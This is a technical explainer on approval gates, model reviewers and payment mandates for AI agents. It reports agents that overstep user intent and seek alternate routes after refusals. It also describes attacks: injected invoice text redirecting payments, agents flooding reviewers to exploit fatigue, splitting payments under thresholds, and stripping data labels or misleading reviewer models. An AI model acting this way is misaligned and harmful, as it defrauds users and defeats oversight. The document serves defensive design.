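A trigger is a condition that makes the gateway send an action for approval. A useful trigger depends on facts the gateway can establish without relying on the agent.

| Trigger | What the gateway checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | The tool's class, such as pay or delete | Harm from a class that the rules allow |
| Amount | The typed amount in the descriptor | A large payment split into small ones |
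| First-time recipient | The gateway's own record of past recipients | Fraud involving a known recipient |
| Untrusted source | Where each argument came from | A value whose source the system lost track of |

A EUR 5,000 threshold would miss the invoice fraud, but requiring approval for first-time recipients would catch it, because the company has never paid account 9931. This rule would add few requests, since payments to known accounts, such as next month's to account 1207, would go through without one. As with the supplier file, the agent must not be able to change the list of past recipients, so the gateway should build it from payments it has released. Catching a payment split into amounts below the threshold requires a limit on the running total.

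Coding agents often ask for approval based instead on whether an action needs to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the cases for its coding agent, Codex, which include blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to a new website and commands that request wider permissions. The sandbox can detect most of these without interpreting the command, which avoids much of the over-asking that Weng found when a gateway only reads commands.

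However, an agent that stays within its boundary isn't necessarily doing what its user wanted. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked without exceeding their permissions. The paper also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. The gateway therefore has to base its triggers on an action's effects, because a rule that stops one command from sending a file won't stop a different command that sends the same file.

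### When an argument comes from untrusted content

The last trigger in the table needs information-flow tracking, in which software labels data with its source and carries the label along as the agent uses the data. Two research systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, do this. In CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, while a second model, which can't use tools, reads untrusted content. A separate program runs the plan and tracks where each value came from. FIDES, from Microsoft researchers, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. Before a tool call, either system can check the labels on the call's arguments against a policy. If they don't comply, the system can refuse the call or request approval.

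Such labels would let the gateway detect that account 9931 came from an invoice and not from the user or the supplier file. But account 1207 is printed on genuine invoices, so requiring approval for every account number from an invoice would stop every payment. The trigger works better if the system takes account numbers from the supplier file by default, because an account that comes only from a document is then unusual enough to justify a request.

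The untrusted label also spreads. If a model summarizes an untrusted email, the summary has to count as untrusted, and so does anything the model derives from it. After a few hours of work, most of what the agent handles may carry the label, so the approval trigger fires constantly. CaMeL limits this by separating planning from reading, but it suits tasks that the model can plan before reading the data.

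Developers' tools are beginning to include this approach. Microsoft has added a specification for such checks, called Agent Control Specification, to its Agent Governance Toolkit. Just before a tool call, the software running the agent checks the tool's name, its arguments and any data labels against fixed rules, which can allow the call, warn, refuse or escalate to a reviewer. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent has permission to post to Slack, which is harmless for a meeting summary but risky once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control can't distinguish the two cases because the agent uses the same credential in both.

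Microsoft's example uses a beta version, 0.3.1. The specification doesn't keep a history of the session, so it relies on the surrounding software to report what the agent has read. An agent that can tamper with that software can remove the label before the check.

### Why people stop reading requests

Repeated approval requests from an agent can wear people down until they approve without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Login prompts had a similar problem before agents did. Some companies confirm each login by sending a notification to the employee's phone, and an attacker with a stolen password can trigger one after another until the employee approves one by mistake or to make them stop. Security warnings can wear people down even without an attacker, because someone who dismisses the same harmless warning every day learns to dismiss it unread.

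Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives from the company's own staff.

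A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic used the results to support a change to its product, so the 13.6% may be lower than the rate in ordinary use. The artificial conditions are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because they were the same early and late.

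Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of trust. A product that turns repeated approvals into a permanent permission could therefore act on a preference the user never had.

Many people also turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because Python can run any program the agent writes.

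*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fell into both groups. The two problems are related, since users have little reason to keep prompts on if they contain no useful information.

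### Limiting floods of requests

A compromised agent can create fatigue deliberately by sending requests until the reviewer approves one. Agent Step-Up's standard rules limit this in several ways:

- Each session can have only one request waiting, and the gateway merges identical retries.
- Each session can make at most six calls a minute.
- Each user can have at most three requests waiting across all sessions.
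- After three refusals, the gateway locks the requester out.

The limits reduced flooding's success rate against the simulated perceptual reviewer, which sometimes misses a change, from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

That rate is still high because limits reduce the number of tries without making the reviewer better at judging each one. If a reviewer wrongly approves one bad request in five, an attacker with 20 independent tries would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰), and one with three tries would still succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The tests also ran within a single session, so they don't measure how well the limit works across sessions.

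The lockout may be most useful as an alarm. Three refusals in a row suggest that something is wrong with the agent, and a person can investigate before restoring its access. An attacker could trigger the lockout on purpose to stop the company's genuine payments, but a late payment is easier to fix than a stolen one.

Few developers get such limits by default. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the agent runtimes they audited, and none of the seven limited the number of waiting requests. In five of them, the model raised 20 requests in a single turn. Microsoft's toolkit, which leaves rate limits to the developer, opened 50 requests.

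### How many requests to send

To compare approval rules, Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each request made the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. These are the results for their central estimate of how quickly a reviewer tires:

| When the gateway asks | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Every action | 35% |
| Amounts and new payees only | 31% |
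| Never | 62% |

Asking about amounts and new payees did slightly better than asking about everything, but the two rules failed in different ways. Under the narrower rule, 25 percentage points of the 31% came from actions that went through without a request, and about six came from requests that the reviewer saw and wrongly approved. When the gateway asked about everything, every successful attack involved a tired reviewer approving a request.

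These figures rest on the team's assumptions about how alert the reviewer was at the start and how much each request wore the reviewer down, not on measurements of people. Changing those assumptions changed how the rules ranked. The narrower rule looks better if people tire quickly, because extra requests then do more harm, but asking about everything works better if they hardly tire, because it leaves no gaps. Anthropic's testers provide one real estimate of the decline, but they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and no rule about when to ask would make up for that many misses.

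The simulation shows that removing approval requests is safe only if the remaining ones cover the harmful actions. In line with this, OpenAI advises Codex users to make narrow changes to the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, such as adding one scratch folder or allowing one specific test command. A rule that allows every Python command would remove more requests, but also most of the protection.

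### The case for letting a model approve

A model can decide on the requests that people would otherwise approve without reading. When Anthropic gave its auto-mode classifier the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study, it blocked 937 (89%), and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so their review would have added little.

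Model review also removes most interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted users for the other 720. The reviewing model approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask its user after the other three.

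Gomes and McPeak report a similar pattern at Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Cursor's model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

There is also some evidence of protection against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it used Auto-review.

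The Claude result is weak evidence of the reviewing model's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed. The Codex comparison is more informative, but full access also removes the sandbox, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reviewer. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

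### The case against

The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but mistook something the user had written for permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

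In the same tests, reducing interruptions meant missing more overeager actions. The classifier applies a quick filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but 90.2% when deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses minor. Their testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't permitted, and the team doesn't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

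Anything a reviewing model reads can also influence it. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and all tool results from a session before its classifier reviews it, leaving the user's messages and the tool calls. This keeps out the agent's justifications and text from hostile documents, and it improved the classifier's results on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

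With less information, the classifier also can't tell where a value came from. In the invoice case, nothing it saw would show that account 9931 was wrong, so the gateway would still have to check the supplier file.

### What the main coding agents do

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found safety controls that ranged from almost none to several layers. Four widely used products also have different defaults:

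| Product | Default | What the reviewing model can read |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Model review on Pro, Max and Team plans | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls |
| Codex | The user reviews requests to leave the sandbox; model review is optional | Messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| Cursor | Model review for new users | The action in context, and project files it chooses to open |
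| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | The user reviews actions that no rule has approved; model review is optional | Proposed actions, the user's instructions to the reviewer, and the user's answers to questions |

The default can also depend on where a person runs the agent. In VS Code, Claude by default asks before editing files, even though Claude Code itself now defaults to model review on most plans.

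Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the task if no user is present. Returning to manual approval lets a hostile agent try again with a human reviewer who is probably less careful than the classifier, so stopping seems safer when the agent may be compromised.

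If a user disagrees with a refusal, Codex lets them approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewing model checks again. The approval does not cover similar actions.

When an agent is working unattended, an approval request that nobody can answer should count as denied. Claude Code's background agents work this way, according to *Harness Engineering*. In VS Code, a command can't leave the sandbox if it needs a person's approval to do so and nobody is there to give it.

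For routine coding in a sandbox, the evidence favours a reviewing model over a developer who clicks through hundreds of approval prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and a person should also review payments to new accounts. The gateway should use fixed triggers to determine which actions need a person's approval before a model reviews any of them.

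## Permissions that cover several future actions

The company pays Northfield Paper every month, usually a similar amount to the same account. After approving a few nearly identical cards, the finance manager may want to approve the next several payments in advance. Many products offer this through a button such as "allow similar" or "always allow", which creates a grant. Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue.

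When a user approves several future actions at once, no one reviews each action before it runs, so instructions hidden in an invoice can trigger any action the grant covers. The attacker's gain depends on which actions the product counts as similar to the approved one. If the grant covers the whole bank transfer tool, an injected instruction can send money to the attacker's account, 9931, without further approval. If it covers payments to "Northfield Paper" by name, the attacker only has to put that name beside a different account number. Even a grant limited to Northfield's own account, 1207, lets a compromised agent overpay Northfield, though the payer can probably get that money back.

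Some products already keep grants fairly narrow. According to Kodathala and colleagues, OpenClaw ties "allow always" to a command's exact arguments and the folder it runs in, but the grant is unsigned.

### Writing a grant from an approved payment

In Agent Step-Up, a reviewer creates a grant by ticking "allow similar" on a card they are approving. The gateway then writes the grant from that action's descriptor, so the agent can't choose its terms. The reviewer's signature covers the grant. Every argument keeps its approved value unless the grant explicitly lets it vary within a limit. Only amounts (up to a cap) and free text (up to a set length) can vary, so recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The grant also has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry.

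A grant for the monthly payments might look like this:

```yaml
created_from: payment approved on 2026-12-04
tool: bank_transfer
user: accounts-team
agent: invoice-agent
fixed:
  payee: "Northfield Paper"
  account: "...1207"
  currency: "EUR"
free:
  amount: at most "4800.00"
limits:
  uses: 6
  total: "27000.00"
  spacing: one payment per calendar month
  expires: 2027-06-30
```

Agent Step-Up's grants last only one session. Each monthly invoice would probably start a new session, so this example ties the grant to the user and the agent instead. That gives an attacker more time, because text hidden in a March invoice can make the agent use a grant from December. The example therefore adds a rule that spaces out payments, since a compromised agent could otherwise make several months' payments in a minute.

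Suppose the agent makes three requests in January:

| Request | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January: EUR 4,650 to account 1207 | The fixed fields match and the amount is within every limit | Payment runs without a new card |
| 9 January: EUR 4,650 to account 9931 | The account differs from the one in the grant | Gateway asks the manager |
| 9 January: EUR 4,700 to account 1207 | The grant has already covered a payment in January | Gateway asks the manager |

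The gateway requests approval for the last two because either could be legitimate. Northfield might have changed banks or sent two invoices in a month. If the manager approves the extra January payment, the grant should stay the same. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent can pay a routine USD 3,800 invoice itself but needs a manager's approval to pay USD 50,000 to a new vendor. The approval covers only that payment, and the agent's next proposal is subject to the same limits as before.

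Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to prove that an action under a grant matches the tool and recipient the reviewer approved and does not exceed the approved amount. This proof needs the same three assumptions as the one for single approvals. The limit on the number of uses holds without them.

The proofs don't cover free text, which can do harm even when the recipient is fixed. If a grant lets the agent send an auditor emails with any body text, an injected instruction could make the agent include confidential data. It is safer to allow free text only when the recipient is allowed to see everything the agent can read.

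An auditor may also want to know which actions a person approved individually. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a grant that a person signs with a passkey. The grant lists the permitted actions, the actions that still need fresh approval, and whether the agent may delegate to another agent. Each time the agent acts, it signs a record with separate markers for "within the grant" and "a human approved this specific action". The second marker is valid only if the person also signed that action, so the agent can't claim that the person individually reviewed a payment made under the grant.

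### How grants changed the results for two simulated reviewers

In one of the Agent Step-Up tests, the attacker tried to stretch an earlier approval to a new recipient. The outcome depended heavily on the reviewer:

| Simulated reviewer | Attacks that succeeded without grants | Attacks that succeeded with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, but sometimes misses a changed detail | 20% | 0% |
| Careless, and approves 30% of requests unread | 30% | 70% |

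The careless reviewer did worse with grants, because approving one request without reading it also approved the later uses. For the attentive reviewer, grants reduced the number of successful attacks from four to none. The exact figures are weak evidence, since each comes from 20 trials and depends on assumed error rates.

The experiments also don't show that grants reduce fatigue, which is the main reason to offer them. None of the AgentDojo tasks repeated a similar action, so grants made no difference in the simulated sessions that measured fatigue.

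A gateway could limit the damage from a careless click by asking about the grant separately, after the manager has approved the payment. The second card should show the worst case in plain words, for example "up to EUR 27,000 to account 1207 by 30 June". A company could also require two managers to approve a grant whose total exceeds one manager's approval limit.

### Counting small payments together

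An attacker may not need a grant if the company's rules allow small payments without approval. If the threshold is USD 50, a compromised agent can spend USD 225 by making five payments of USD 45, none of which needs approval.

To catch this, Agent Step-Up keeps a running count of actions and a running total of spending. Its standard limit is five actions or USD 200 in 600 seconds. Four payments bring the total to USD 180, and the fifth would take it to USD 225, so the gateway stops and asks for approval. The limit covers everything done for one user except reading, so the agent can't avoid it by switching tools or starting a new session. No grant can satisfy this request either, so the reviewer has to approve it afresh.

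Splitting succeeded in every trial when the gateway had no such limit and in none when it did. But the first four payments still go through, and an attacker can wait for the window to pass, then repeat them. At USD 180 every ten minutes, the agent could spend USD 1,080 an hour, or nearly USD 26,000 a day, so a company also needs limits on daily and monthly totals. Requiring approval for first-time recipients also helps, because it would stop the first USD 45 payment to an unfamiliar account.

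As with single-use approvals, the gateway has to update the total in the same indivisible operation that releases the payment.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A company's gateway can enforce these limits on its own agents, but an online purchase also involves a merchant and several payment firms. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives each of them a signed permission, called a mandate, to check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate to see what the agent may buy, and the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the Payment Mandate to confirm that the agent may pay for it.

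Both mandates have open and closed forms. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, much like a grant, and a closed one authorises a specific purchase. The merchant signs the final checkout, and both closed mandates include its hash, so a Payment Mandate for one basket doesn't work for another.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The final basket and payment | Conditions for a later purchase |
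| Who authorises the final purchase | The user | The agent, with its own key |
| What the merchant and payment firms check | That the mandates match the purchase and the user authorised them | The same match, the agent's key and the user's conditions |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below USD 100. The purchase would go like this:

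1. The agent drafts open mandates with the user's conditions. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows them to the user for approval. The mandates name the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
2. The user leaves. When the price drops to, say, USD 92, the merchant prepares and signs a checkout.
3. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them.
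4. The merchant and the credential provider each check the closed mandate against the user's conditions before completing their part.

A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can require the user to return and confirm it. The specification also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

To prevent double spending, the agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But a compromised agent can ignore this rule. *ActWithin* (2026) notes that AP2's implementation guidance describes deterministic checks around the agent's signing key to prevent overlapping mandates. Those checks protect the user only if the agent can't reach the key any other way. The firms that receive mandates can also track which ones they have accepted.

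### Verifiable Intent and the move to a standards body

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as an AP2-compatible system for proving later what the user authorised. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind passkeys), calls the two complementary. AP2 standardises how people define and communicate their consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of it.

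*RAILS* (2026) works through an example in which the user is absent. The first credential identifies the user's key, and the next authorizes the agent to spend up to USD 60 at approved merchants. The agent then buys a phone charger for USD 45 and produces final credentials for the merchant and the card network. Anyone checking this chain of credentials can confirm that the agent was allowed to make the payment, but the only evidence that it bought the right charger is its own report.

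Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance. Its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will review and develop them, according to a 28 April announcement (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Google released AP2 version 0.2 with the donation, which added support for purchases made while the user is absent. That was still the documented version on 20 November 2026, according to *ActWithin*, so developers are working with an early standard that may change.

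PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a separate framework that would let firms handling a payment see what the consumer authorised an agent to do.

### What tests of the protocol found

Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks on the checks in version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference code and did not break its binding. For example, an agent couldn't change a payee or currency that an open mandate had fixed.

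The weaknesses they found were in parts that AP2 leaves to the company installing it. Besides letting two merchants look the same, the sample approval card doesn't limit the length of a merchant's name or mark invisible characters in it. Budgets work only if the company's software records what the agent has already spent and passes that figure to the check. If it doesn't, two purchases of USD 600 would both pass under a mandate with a budget of USD 1,000.

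*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists 14 flaws in the same version's Python code, three of which don't occur in the Go version. Three others come from the specification, which the paper says doesn't enforce payee restrictions, fresh nonces or a link to the user's email address. The finding about payees seems to contradict the tests by Kodathala and colleagues. Both could be right if the code enforces any payee restriction in the mandate but the mandate isn't required to have one. Most of the 14 findings come from reading code, and only one was confirmed against a running server.

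In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (September 2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues used Tamarin to examine AP2 and three other protocols. Kodathala and colleagues report that the analysis found consistency issues across all four.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond the signed messages to the agents and tools around them. It lists 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rates eight as high risk in at least one way of deploying it. The ratings assume no extra protections and don't estimate how often attacks would happen. When eight outside experts scored a sample of the threats, 111 of their 120 ratings fell into the same severity band as the team's. No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so the team built its own system to demonstrate the attacks, and nobody yet knows how many real deployments will have these weaknesses.

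One of the eight threats involves "risk_data", a field that the shopping agent fills in and sends with the Payment Mandate. The reference code doesn't check where the field's contents came from, so a compromised agent could state that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. The payment firms might then skip that check. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting the field only as signed information from an authorised source, such as the trusted surface.

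### Why a valid mandate can miss what the user wanted

In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user asks for one camera costing no more than USD 50. A second agent in the shopping system should warn the user if a mandate exceeds the request, but its instructions have been changed to make it more lenient. The merchant's catalogue contains a claim that a USD 50 purchase may need authorisation for up to USD 80, and its price tool returns a range of USD 50 to 80 without naming a payee. The shopping agent copies both into the open mandates.

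The trusted surface shows the USD 80 ceiling and the lack of a payee restriction, but labels them as leeway for the checkout. The second agent gives no warning, and the user approves. The merchant then charges USD 80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid because the user authorised that amount.

The merchant's explanation had the same effect here as an agent's false justification. Aviv and colleagues therefore recommend allowing merchant text to report a price but never to raise a limit or remove a restriction. They also recommend that fixed rules outside the model determine when to warn the user. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction and reject any maximum above the user's limit. To do that, it has to receive the USD 50 limit directly from the user, because in AP2 the shopping agent writes the mandate's contents.

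An attacker can also do harm without exceeding limits that the user set correctly. If the user allows up to USD 100 for running shoes, a merchant's text might steer the agent to a USD 99 pair when a better pair costs USD 70. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) cites measurements showing that merchant text can steer a choice that ends up in a valid AP2 transaction. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) calls mandates strong evidence of the facts signed in them, but not evidence that the basket matched the person's request. Aviv and colleagues point out that formal proofs can also miss this problem if they model the signed messages but not how the agent decided what to put in them.

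Tighter conditions make it harder for an attacker to steer the purchase, but a user who must specify the exact model, seller and price has to do most of the shopping themselves. Reviewing the final basket is more practical when the choice matters, although the user then has to be present.

A mandate can also be narrower than the permission that moves the money. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) calls this the authority gap in its study of cryptocurrency wallets:

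```text
authority gap = what the wallet signature permits
                minus what the mandate permits
```

For example, a mandate might cover one payment of USD 45, while the wallet signature lets the recipient draw up to USD 500 over time. The mandate would be accurate, but it wouldn't stop the recipient from withdrawing more than USD 45. It limits withdrawals only if the signature permits nothing beyond it.

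The Northfield grant also permits more than the company intends, because it allows payments of up to EUR 4,800 a month even when the company owes less. If Northfield bills EUR 3,900 in February, a compromised agent could still send EUR 4,800 without asking for approval. The gateway can prevent this by also requiring each payment to match an unpaid invoice and a delivery in records the agent can't edit.
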